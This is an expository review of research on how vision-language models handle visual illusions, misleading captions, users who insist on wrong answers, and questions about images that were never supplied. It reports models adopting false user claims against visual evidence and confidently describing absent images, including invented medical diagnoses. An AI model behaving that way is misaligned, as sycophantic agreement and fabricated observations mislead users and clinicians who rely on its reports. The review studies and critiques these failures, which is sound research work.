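Sun and colleagues also instructed models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the original ones. They take the rise as evidence that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But the average of the two accuracies fell from 50% to 40%, so the instruction did not make GPT-5 better at telling equal sizes from unequal ones. GPT-5 seems mostly to have switched from answering "same" to answering "different".

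GPT-5 still got every original control right, so this switch depended on the inducing elements, the parts of a figure that mislead people. When these were present and GPT-5 was told to rely on sight, it usually failed to recognise that two shapes were equal. Its representation may contain an illusion that its memory normally corrects, or it may have taken the instruction as a request to say how the figure looks.

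### Asking what is so and asking how it looks

Watanabe's instruction-ladder study deliberately varied this request. Watanabe made new drawings of 25 classic illusions, each with a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. For 13 of the illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer, the reversed version makes the other line or shape look larger or lighter. For the other 12, the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a pattern seems to move, and the expected answer stays the same in the reversed version.

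The "ladder" is a series of eight prompts about the same picture:

| Prompt | What it tells or asks the model |
|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is really longer; which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which looks longer? |
| Warning | Don't be fooled by appearances; which looks longer? |
| Physical fact | Which is actually longer? |
| Illusion | This is an illusion; which looks longer? |
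| Kind | This is an illusion of length; which looks longer? |
| Name | The illusion's name; which looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are equal; which looks longer? |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered three wordings of each prompt, 16 times per wording, with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) switched on and off. Across 300 images, this produced 460,800 answers.

| Model and setting | Illusory answers about the physical fact | Illusory answers about appearance, after the truth | D, after the truth |
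|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

Telling the models that a figure was an illusion, or what it was called, did not reduce illusory answers about its appearance. The warning reduced them, especially with thinking on, but only asking about the physical fact almost eliminated them.

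The share of illusory answers can mislead, because a model may simply prefer to say "top". The last prompt also encourages it to choose a side, by asking which line looks longer "even so". Watanabe therefore calculates a direction measure, D, from the answers that name a side:

D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

Suppose a model answers "top" 80 times out of 100 when the illusion makes the top line look longer, and "same" the other 20 times. It then gives the same answers to the reversed figure, where the bottom line should look longer. It has named the illusory side 80 times and the other side 80 times, so D is 80/160, or 0.5. If it instead answered "bottom" 80 times for the reversed figure, D would be 160/160, or 1. A value above 0.5 means that the answers follow the inducing elements rather than a fixed preference for one side.

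With thinking off, Haiku had a D of only 0.55 after being told the truth, so its 71% rate of illusory answers is weak evidence that it responded to the illusion. Sonnet's answers usually followed the inducing elements. On control images, Sonnet mostly gave the side the prompt falsely named, but on illusion images it usually gave the illusory side instead.

For the yes-or-no figures, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. For five figures in the study, the controls also received the illusory answer. Both models called the Fraser figure a spiral even after Watanabe removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. They also reported movement in control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, and a triangle in a control version of the Kanizsa figure, whose notched discs normally suggest one. For these four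 figures, at least 90% of answers about the controls were illusory in every setting.

For the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, both models usually said that the control image rotated, though people see it as still. On the illusion images, Sonnet with thinking enabled almost always named the direction of rotation people see, while Haiku named the same direction regardless of the picture. The figure's overall shape therefore seems to have prompted the reports of movement, but Sonnet's choice of direction depended on details of the image.

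The models' accuracy about physical facts is less impressive than it first appears, because the correct physical answer is always "same" in the illusions where they are asked which line or shape is larger or lighter. A model could recognise the figure, recall that the two are equal and answer correctly without comparing them. The models detected real differences of 10% in 77% to 100% of cases, but Watanabe tested this only on images without the elements that cause the illusion.

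VI-Probe combined real differences with inducing elements, and GPT-5 nearly always failed. But it used older models and did not ask separately how a figure looked. Shinozaki and colleagues also combined real differences with inducing elements, and they did ask separately how a figure looked, but they used even older models. It is therefore still unknown whether Sonnet 5.5 would notice a real difference inside a Müller-Lyer figure.

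### What "it looks longer" could mean

Watanabe's results fit either a biased representation of the lines or learned knowledge of how people describe such figures. The direction measure cannot distinguish between these explanations. A model could get a D of 1 by learning that a circle among small circles looks larger, then applying this rule to a new drawing and its reversed version.

Telling the model the truth about an illusion doesn't show whether it has a biased representation or has learnt how people describe illusions. A model that has learnt from people's descriptions would also have learnt that illusions persist after people know the truth. Correct answers about the physical fact are also compatible with both explanations, because a model with a biased representation could correct its answer from memory, as people do.

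Less familiar images make recall less likely. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs of real-world illusions, such as a van with a convertible painted on its side. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. When models were asked only to describe the photographs, roughly 30% to 60% of their replies favoured neither the illusion nor the truth, mostly because they ignored the part that creates the illusion. The models' mistakes are therefore not simply the ones people make, but the accuracy scores do not show whether the models represented the scene wrongly or represented it correctly and misjudged it.

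Watanabe and colleagues used a figure that none of the models they asked could name. It shows a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but the answers of 131 people averaged 4.65, counting from the top. Five models also chose dots that were too low, with averages from 4.3 to 8.0.

Watanabe and colleagues examined only one model internally, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Using a probe, they could read the angle of the line from the vision encoder's output with an average error of about two degrees. They then checked which digit the model would favour if processing stopped at each layer of its language part. The correct answer, 1, led in the middle layers before 5 replaced it near the end. They conclude that the model's vision is accurate and that the bias enters later, probably from human descriptions in the training data. Of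 the eight prompts they compared, only the one that disclosed the answer brought the model close to the correct answer.

The figure has a serious weakness as a test because the correct answer is always the top dot, so every mistake must be too low. A model that guessed near the middle of the column would seem to show the human bias. Some answers suggest a preference for certain numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 when counting from the top and 4.0 when counting from the bottom, although the two counts for the same dot must add up to 12. Without images that have other correct answers, it is also unclear whether the early lead of the digit 1 came from the picture.

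A better test would use an unfamiliar illusion and gradually change the real difference between the things being compared. If the parts of the figure that cause the illusion make a model represent one line as 10% too long, shortening that line by about 10% should make the two look equal to the model, and shortening it further should make the other look longer. A model that only repeats how people describe the figure would not be expected to change its answer at that point.

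## Tests with misleading text

Tests with misleading text keep the picture fixed and change the accompanying words, such as a caption, the wording of the question or a claim by the user, whereas experiments with counterfactual images and illusions mostly change the picture. If the answer changes by more than it would between repeated runs, the words caused the change. The change may reflect either perceptual or judgmental bias.

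### False captions

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. They paired each question in turn with three kinds of text. Matching text supported the right answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text had nothing to do with the picture. Each text followed a warning to the model that it might contain errors.

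The table shows results for everyday photographs.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with corrupted text | Preference for corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

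To measure the preference for text, Deng and colleagues first had each model answer from the picture alone and from the text alone. They kept the questions on which these two answers differed and checked which one the model gave when it had both sources:

preference for text = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

If a model gives the text's answer to 30 of 100 such questions, the image's answer to 50 and some third answer to 20, its preference for text is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the calculation excludes the third answers. Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was only 29%, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, so it must often have given wrong answers that matched neither source. False text can therefore lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't copy it.

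In the web page test, models had to name the brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. A phishing site can insert a false brand name into that code. When the code contradicted the screenshot, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the false name about 1% of the time. The accuracy of Molmo-7B, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%. Phi-3.5 relied more on the text when it came before the image. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model inherited from its language component a bias towards earlier material, but text placed first can also alter the image tokens.

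Further training helped much more than instructions did. After training on 1,000 examples that included matching, corrupted and irrelevant text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71.3% of questions correctly with corrupted text, up from 28.7%. Its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, but this was still ten points above its accuracy without added text, so it continued to benefit from true descriptions. Qwen2-VL-7B, by contrast, seems mostly to have learnt to ignore the text. Its accuracy with corrupted text rose from 50.8% to 82.7%, but after training, matching text raised its accuracy by only about three points.

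Deng and colleagues suspect that models rely on text because developers train them on far more text than image-text pairs. They derive upper limits on a model's expected error after training on N text-only examples and M examples with images. The limit for questions with images contains a term proportional to N/(N + M), and the limit for text-only questions contains one proportional to M/(N + M). When N is much larger than M, the first term is large and the second is small. But the actual error may be lower than the upper limit, so the derivation makes the explanation plausible without confirming it.

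### Users who insist on a wrong answer

A user's claim differs from a caption because a model may respond to it with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions were about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that invite social stereotypes.

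The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then had a user assert a wrong answer in five ways. The user made the claim either with the question or, in a second version of the test, after the model had answered, with the model's earlier reasoning still in view. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, averaged across the five ways of asserting it.

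| What the user does | Claim made with the question | Claim made after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer plainly | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claims authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claims that other people agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Gives it as a personal belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Expresses strong confidence | 24.0% | 23.8% |

When the claim came with the question, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the wrong answer in 17% of cases and Mistral Small 4 in 60%. If the models had already answered before seeing the claim, Grok 4.2's rate fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%.

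Surprisingly, a plain statement has a stronger effect than a claim to authority. It still had the strongest effect when Islam and colleagues reworded each kind of pressure in three other ways. One possible reason is that a model treats a plain statement as one of the problem's given facts, whereas "I am sure that" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. If so, some answers that look like attempts to please the user may come from a mistake about what the question takes for granted.

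Islam and colleagues also gave models back the reasoning they had written before the user interfered. On the mathematical figures, this restored the correct answer in 79.2% of the cases where the model had given in. They conclude that the altered reasoning produces the wrong answer. The result shows that the answer depends heavily on the written reasoning. But the original reasoning may contain, or nearly contain, the correct answer, so a model could recover it without consulting the picture again. The experiment therefore can't show whether the user's claim had changed the model's representation of the figure.

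Researchers also use the term "visual sycophancy" for cases in which the user makes no claim. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with blank ones and asked nine open models the original questions. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the model's internal signals indicated that the image was blank and its output probabilities depended on the image, but it still gave a made-up answer. Another 18.6% were language shortcuts, in which the image made little difference to the answer.

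The rate of visual sycophancy rose with model size in two families, from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2 Vision. It almost disappeared in the newer Qwen3-VL, so training can apparently remove the behavior. Hong and Quan call it sycophancy because the model produces the kind of answer the question calls for. It could equally be a tendency to always give an answer, which has little to do with agreeing.

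### Separating sensitivity from criterion

A caption that says "a dog in a garden" could make a model worse at telling whether a picture contains a dog, or it could leave that ability unchanged and make the model more likely to say yes whether or not a dog is there. Accuracy falls in both cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to analyse decisions based on noisy evidence, distinguishes between these two effects.

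The method needs pictures with a dog and pictures without one. A "yes" to a picture with a dog is a hit, and a "yes" to a picture without one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each picture produces some amount of internal evidence for a dog, and that this amount follows one bell curve for pictures with dogs and another for pictures without. Pictures with dogs produce more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

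Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The measure c gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative c means that the observer is readier to say yes. (Some texts print the formula for c without the minus sign, which reverses its meaning.)

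Suppose a model given a neutral caption has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. A caption that names the dog raises the hit rate to 93% and the false-alarm rate to 42%. The z values are then 1.48 and −0.20, so d′ is still 1.68, but c falls to −0.64.

| Case | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
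| Neutral caption | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Caption naming the dog | 93% | 42% | 75.5% | 1.68 | −0.64 |
| True loss of sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

The caption that names the dog lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, although the model can tell the pictures apart exactly as well as before. In the last row, the model is worse at telling them apart, but its bias toward answering yes is no higher.

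Wixted (2026) warns in *Signal Detection Theory* that researchers still often test only one of two kinds of item, such as familiar faces without new ones. A person who says "yes, I saw that face before" to 25 familiar faces may have an excellent memory or may say yes to every face. Studies of misleading text have the same weakness when every claim by the user is false. Islam and colleagues' rates show how often models adopt false claims, but not whether they adopt true ones more readily. A model that always adopts the user's answer and one that usually does so for good reason could get similar results on such a test.

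In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the conduct in a picture was morally acceptable, then had a user dispute the answer without offering new evidence. Open models gave in 33.5% to 42.9% of the time on average, and commercial models 7.3% to 16.4%. The models that corrected more of their mistakes also abandoned more of their correct answers, as would be expected if models differed mainly in how readily they change an answer.

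A prompt that made models reason from visual details cut the rate of giving in to misleading text from 26.98% to 0.71% on one set of pictures and from 61.00% to 2.17% on another. A model that never changed its answer would also score close to zero, so telling whether the prompt improved judgment requires checking that models still accept correct objections.

### What a shifted criterion leaves open

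Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, used a simulated Müller-Lyer illusion to show that a change in c can reflect a change in perception, not just in judgment. Comparing d′ with c therefore isn't enough to separate changes in perception from changes in judgment.

Witt and colleagues simulated an observer that sorted lines into short (5 cm) and long (7 cm). Its impression of each length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and it answered "long" whenever a line looked longer than 6 cm. Without an illusion, it would call about 80% of long lines and 20% of short lines long. If outward-pointing tails make every line look about 0.8 cm longer, close to the 13% they used, those figures rise to 93% and 43%. Although the lines look longer to this observer and its rule for answering hasn't changed, sensitivity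 (d′) stays at 1.67 and the bias measure (c) falls from 0 to −0.67.

If the lines look as long as they are, but the observer instead starts to call any line over 5.2 cm "long", the hit rate is again 93% and the false-alarm rate 43%. The measure c is the criterion's position relative to the two curves, so moving both curves one way has the same effect as moving the criterion the other way. Data on hits and false alarms therefore can't distinguish these two observers, however much is collected.

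Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which half the trials contain no signal. A perceptual bias then moves only the signal curve, which changes d′, so a change in c reflects the decision. A photograph without a dog doesn't meet this condition, because it still shows something. A caption that mentions a dog could make a fox in the picture more dog-like in the model's representation, which would raise false alarms as well as hits. Asking whether an animal has four legs or five doesn't meet the condition either, because the choice is between two kinds of picture. A caption that shifts only c in these tasks could therefore be biasing either the model's perception or its judgment.

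In *Cognitive Impenetrability of Vision*, Pylyshyn accepts that a shift in the criterion can reflect a change in perception, although his case would be stronger if it could not. Many experiments had found that expectation shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. In one by Arthur Samuel, listeners judged whether noise had replaced a speech sound or been added to it. When the sentence was predictable, they reported more words as intact but were no worse at telling the two apart. Pylyshyn cites such results in support of his view, but he notes that expectation might lower the threshold for visual features that serve as cues to a category. That would be a change in perception, but it would appear as a shift in the criterion.

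He also doubts that a change in d′ proves an effect on perception. If expectation makes observers more willing to accept a cue that two categories share, they will also make false alarms when shown the other category. If an experiment never tests that category, those errors will go undetected and sensitivity will appear to improve. More broadly, he calls the usual methods' division of the process into evaluating a stimulus and choosing a response "too coarse". Evaluating a stimulus includes recognising it. Recognition draws on memory and knowledge, even if early vision, his name for the stage of seeing that he holds is closed to beliefs and expectations, does not.

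The same complaint applies to everything in a model between the vision encoder and the final layer. Signal detection can show that a caption biases a model toward saying yes, which rules out a simple loss of detail as the whole explanation. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out at which stage the caption acts. They can inspect the model's vectors directly, which avoids one difficulty of human experiments, where participants may guess what the experimenter wants and answer accordingly.

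### Correct about the picture, wrong in the sentence

Asking about the same picture in several ways gives indirect evidence. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the sentence alone suggests volleyball.

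They also asked five yes-or-no questions about each picture:

- **Evidence:** Is soccer being played in the image?
- **Relationships:** Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball?
- **Misleading alternatives:** Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer?

A model that always says yes fails the last two checks, and one that guesses at random passes all five only once in 32 attempts on average. If a model passes all five and still writes "volleyball", it has apparently registered the relevant facts, but the sentence has overridden them, as judgmental bias predicts.

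Such cases occur but are uncommon. Fang and colleagues compared sentences that strongly favoured a wrong word with sentences that favoured it less. They counted a sentence as favouring the wrong word very strongly if the model, without the picture, gave that word at least 99 times the probability of the right one. The table covers only cases in which a model had passed all the visual checks.

| Model | Correct word, weaker pull | Correct word, very strong pull | Difference in points |
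|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% | 95.6% | −2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% | 92.3% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 91.8% | −3.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 97.7% | 89.9% | −7.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 92.6% | 90.5% | −2.1 |

All five models did worse when the pull was very strong, but the differences are based on few errors. The largest difference was for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B, which made ten errors in 99 cases with a very strong pull and one in 43 otherwise. Even with a very strong pull, models that had passed the checks chose a correct word about nine times in ten.

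Most of the errors that the wording encouraged occurred alongside a failed visual check. Four of the models passed the first two kinds of check 64% to 93% of the time in cases where they kept the wrong word after seeing the picture, but they rejected the misleading alternatives only 16% to 30% of the time. When the picture led them to correct the word, they rejected the alternatives 53% to 61% of the time. Part of this pattern could come from a tendency to say yes, since "yes" is the right answer to the first three questions and "no" to the last two. The models may also have failed to work out who was playing what, which would be a perceptual failure or a perceptual bias.

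To test the effect of wording more directly, Fang and colleagues rephrased sentences without changing what they said about the picture. In one, a woman "holding up" a mushroom to a girl became a woman holding it "in front of" her. They made 100 such pairs for each model, 500 in all, and found that wording that suggested a word less strongly could change the word the model chose while its answers to the visual checks stayed the same. They searched for pairs that had this effect, so the results show that it happens but not how often.

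Leading questions have a similarly modest effect on the colours models report. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models saw recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. Asking for the colour of "the banana" instead of "the object" made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to name the colour shown. As the researchers removed colour from the picture, the word "banana" gained relative influence in five of the six models, as it should when the visual evidence gets weaker.

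### Weighing words against the image

A model that gives some weight to text is not necessarily making a mistake. If two imperfect sources describe the same quantity, the best estimate usually lies between them and closer to the more reliable one. Suppose an image and a sentence both indicate the position of a marker on a ruler. When the errors of both sources follow bell curves and are independent, the best estimate is:

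estimate = w × image value + (1 − w) × text value

w = σ_t² / (σ_v² + σ_t²)

Here σ_v is the observer's typical error using the image alone, and σ_t is its typical error using the text alone. If these are 0.05 and 0.10, the image should get a weight of 0.01 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.8. An image value of 0.40 and a text value of 0.50 then give an estimate of 0.42. The typical error of the combined estimate is about 0.045, less than with either source alone.

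People come close to following this rule when they judge an object by sight and touch, and they rely more on touch when the experimenter blurs what they see. They stop combining the two signals if the signals seem to come from different things.

Two researchers, Xie and Alanwar, tested whether six open models follow the rule. Each image showed a red marker on a ruled line, at one of six levels of blur. An accompanying sentence gave the marker's position either exactly or as a range of up to half the line. Xie and Alanwar told the models that the image and the sentence described the same marker, but the two values differed slightly on many trials, which made it possible to calculate how much weight the models gave each source.

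The researchers measured each model's error with each source alone and calculated how an ideal observer with the same errors would weight the sources. They plotted the model's weights against the ideal ones. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts its reliance on the image as much as the ideal observer does, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust at all.

| Model | Slope if the text's error follows a bell curve | Slope if the stated range is a firm limit |
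|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because a sentence that places the marker "between 0.4 and 0.6" excludes every position outside that range. By this standard, the models made 11% to 82% of the adjustment they should have made. All six relied more on the image when it was clearer or when the text was vaguer.

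But the models seem to choose between the image and the text more often than they blend them, and reliability affects which one they choose. Between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, whereas an observer that combined the sources would usually give answers somewhere between the two. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may have copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others, rather than blending the two on each trial.

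The models also relied on the image too little in some cases and too much in others. Without the ruler's markings, the image was hard to read, and five models gave it an average weight of 0.07 or less, where the ideal was up to 0.20. When the image was clean and the text gave the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the text alone was enough to answer.

### When it is reasonable to defer to text

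How far a model should trust a caption depends on how often captions are right. Take a model that answers correctly from the picture 85% of the time, about the level of Qwen2-VL-7B on photographs. If its reading of the picture disagrees with the caption and one of the two must be right, the odds in favour of the caption are:

(caption's accuracy × 0.15) : (caption's error rate × 0.85)

If captions are right 98% of the time, the odds that the caption is right are 0.147 to 0.017, or nearly nine to one, so the model should accept it. If captions are right half the time, the odds are 0.15 to 0.85, so the model should trust the picture. Most captions in training data probably describe their images correctly, so some deference to text is sensible. It becomes a fault in an experiment with many false captions, particularly when the model has been warned that the text may be wrong.

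Rational deference should therefore vary with the clarity of the picture and the reliability of the source, whereas a model that merely complies follows the text regardless. The evidence that models defer rationally is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the image when they were confident of their answer from the image and unsure of their answer from the text, and to follow the text when the opposite was true. This fits rational weighting, as do the slopes in the marker experiment.

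Other results look more like compliance. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image barely changed its preference. The models Islam and colleagues tested gave in to a bare assertion more often than to a claim of expertise, although an expert's opinion is normally better evidence. A user who disputes an answer without giving a reason offers little evidence about the picture, unless the user can see it better than the model.

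Experiments could test whether a model weighs text by its reliability or simply follows it. The model might first see captions from two sources, along with the correct answers, and learn that one source is right nine times in ten and the other only half the time. A rational observer would then trust the first source more, especially about blurred pictures, while a compliant one would treat both sources alike.

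The distinction matters in practice in medicine, where a doctor's note often accompanies a scan. In Islam and colleagues' pathology questions, the user asserted the opposite of the right answer. When the user did this after the model's first answer, the most affected model made concessions to the user's claim in its reasoning in 95.7% of cases. But a user contradicting a model is very different from a note reporting a patient's symptoms, because the symptoms are real evidence about the disease.

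Suppose that 10% of patients who get a certain scan have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the scan is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, so seeing one raises the probability to 31%. If the patient's clinical note also reports a fever and a cough, which together multiply the odds by nine independently of the shadow, the probability rises to 80%, and a model that changes its diagnosis to pneumonia after reading the note is reasoning correctly.

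The note should not, however, change how the model describes the scan. If it leads the model to describe the faint shadow as a dense one, the doctor will treat the description as new evidence from the image and combine it with the symptoms they already know about, counting the symptoms twice. In the example, multiplying the odds by nine a second time raises the probability from 80% to 97% without any new evidence. A useful test would therefore include scans with and without the disease, pair each scan with accurate, misleading and neutral notes, and ask separately what the scan shows and what the patient probably has.

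## Tests with the image missing

If a model receives a question about a picture but not the picture itself, anything it reports seeing must come from its prior and the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to a picture it does have.

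Ma and colleagues also withheld images, but to measure priors, and they invited the model to give its best guess. A mirage test gives the model no hint that anything is missing, and the right response is to say that there is no image.

### Descriptions of absent pictures

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions, without an image or further instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average.

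The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

GPT-5 also acted as the judge. It checked whether each reply mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty, and every other reply counted as a mirage. This rule is a little too broad, because it also counts replies that answer from general knowledge without describing a picture.

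The rate also depends on the rest of the prompt. An instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' own apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this difference. That line is false, so some of the resulting mirages may occur because the models rely on the user's text, as with a false caption.

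The evidence that imagined medical images are skewed towards disease comes from one model and a prompt that falsely claimed an image was provided. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the missing image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases much more often overall, including melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

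Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that a model fills the gap with the images it associates with the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

When the image is missing, the probability of each answer is a sum over the images that could have accompanied the question. If most of the mole photographs a model associates with such questions show melanoma, "melanoma" will be a likely answer. Ahmed and colleagues argue that images usually enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the skew. Asking for a final diagnosis may add to the skew by implying that there is something to diagnose.

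### Benchmark accuracy without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general. They tested four models and calculated how much of their accuracy remained:

share kept = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks. These percentages make the models look worse than they are, because the formula does not subtract the score a model would get by chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the scans and guesses at random without them would score about 50% without the scans, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

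Random guessing would score about 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each. To correct for this, the last column of the table shows the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting 20 percentage points from each.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
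| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case they tested, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts behind this table contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Their counts for MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, also contradict the claim for that model.

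Even after the correction, models can answer many of these questions from the text. Some medical questions describe the patient's case, so a doctor could often guess well without the image too. But the share kept without the images doesn't show how a model reached its answers when it had them. A model that could guess half the answers from the text may still use the images for all of them.

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public practice questions, without the X-rays. On a hidden test set, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

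The small model cannot read an X-ray, so it must have found many of the correct answers from clues in the questions and answer options. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, and beating radiologists on it does not show greater medical skill. The multimodal models may not have used the same clues, since the small model was trained specifically on the benchmark's patterns.

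To make benchmarks harder to answer from text, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks remained. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter itself lowers the score, because it kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image, and the model is wrong again whenever it repeats one of those answers. A score below 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model sees worse than chance.

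### Why accuracy falls when a model has to guess

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and the same in two. If the change of prompt had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand trials, so the difference is probably real.

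The researchers infer that the model has two modes of response. It draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it treats an image as present, but reasons more conservatively from the question's text when it treats its answer as a guess. They acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

More cautious answering could produce the drop by itself. Suppose a model would answer 48 of 100 questions correctly. When told that the image is missing, it declines to answer 12 of them, including six it would have got right. Its accuracy falls to 42% only because it answers fewer questions, and it is still right on about 48% of the 88 it does answer. The prompts required one answer to every question, which should have limited refusals, but caution could also have lowered accuracy by leading the model to choose safer-sounding options.

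The two prompts also differed in more than whether the model was told the image was missing. The added instruction required a written reason, which the original prompt did not. It also came after an instruction to answer from the image, so the model had to reconcile the two.

Describing an imagined image could also help a model as ordinary reasoning does. For example, writing down the typical findings of a disease could guide its choice of option. A model told to guess may skip this step. That would be a difference in method, but it would not require a separate mode with access to otherwise unavailable clues.

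Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which is some evidence that models recognise patterns in particular benchmarks. But GPT-5.1's prompts named the benchmark both with and without the instruction to guess, so naming it cannot explain why that instruction lowered the model's score.

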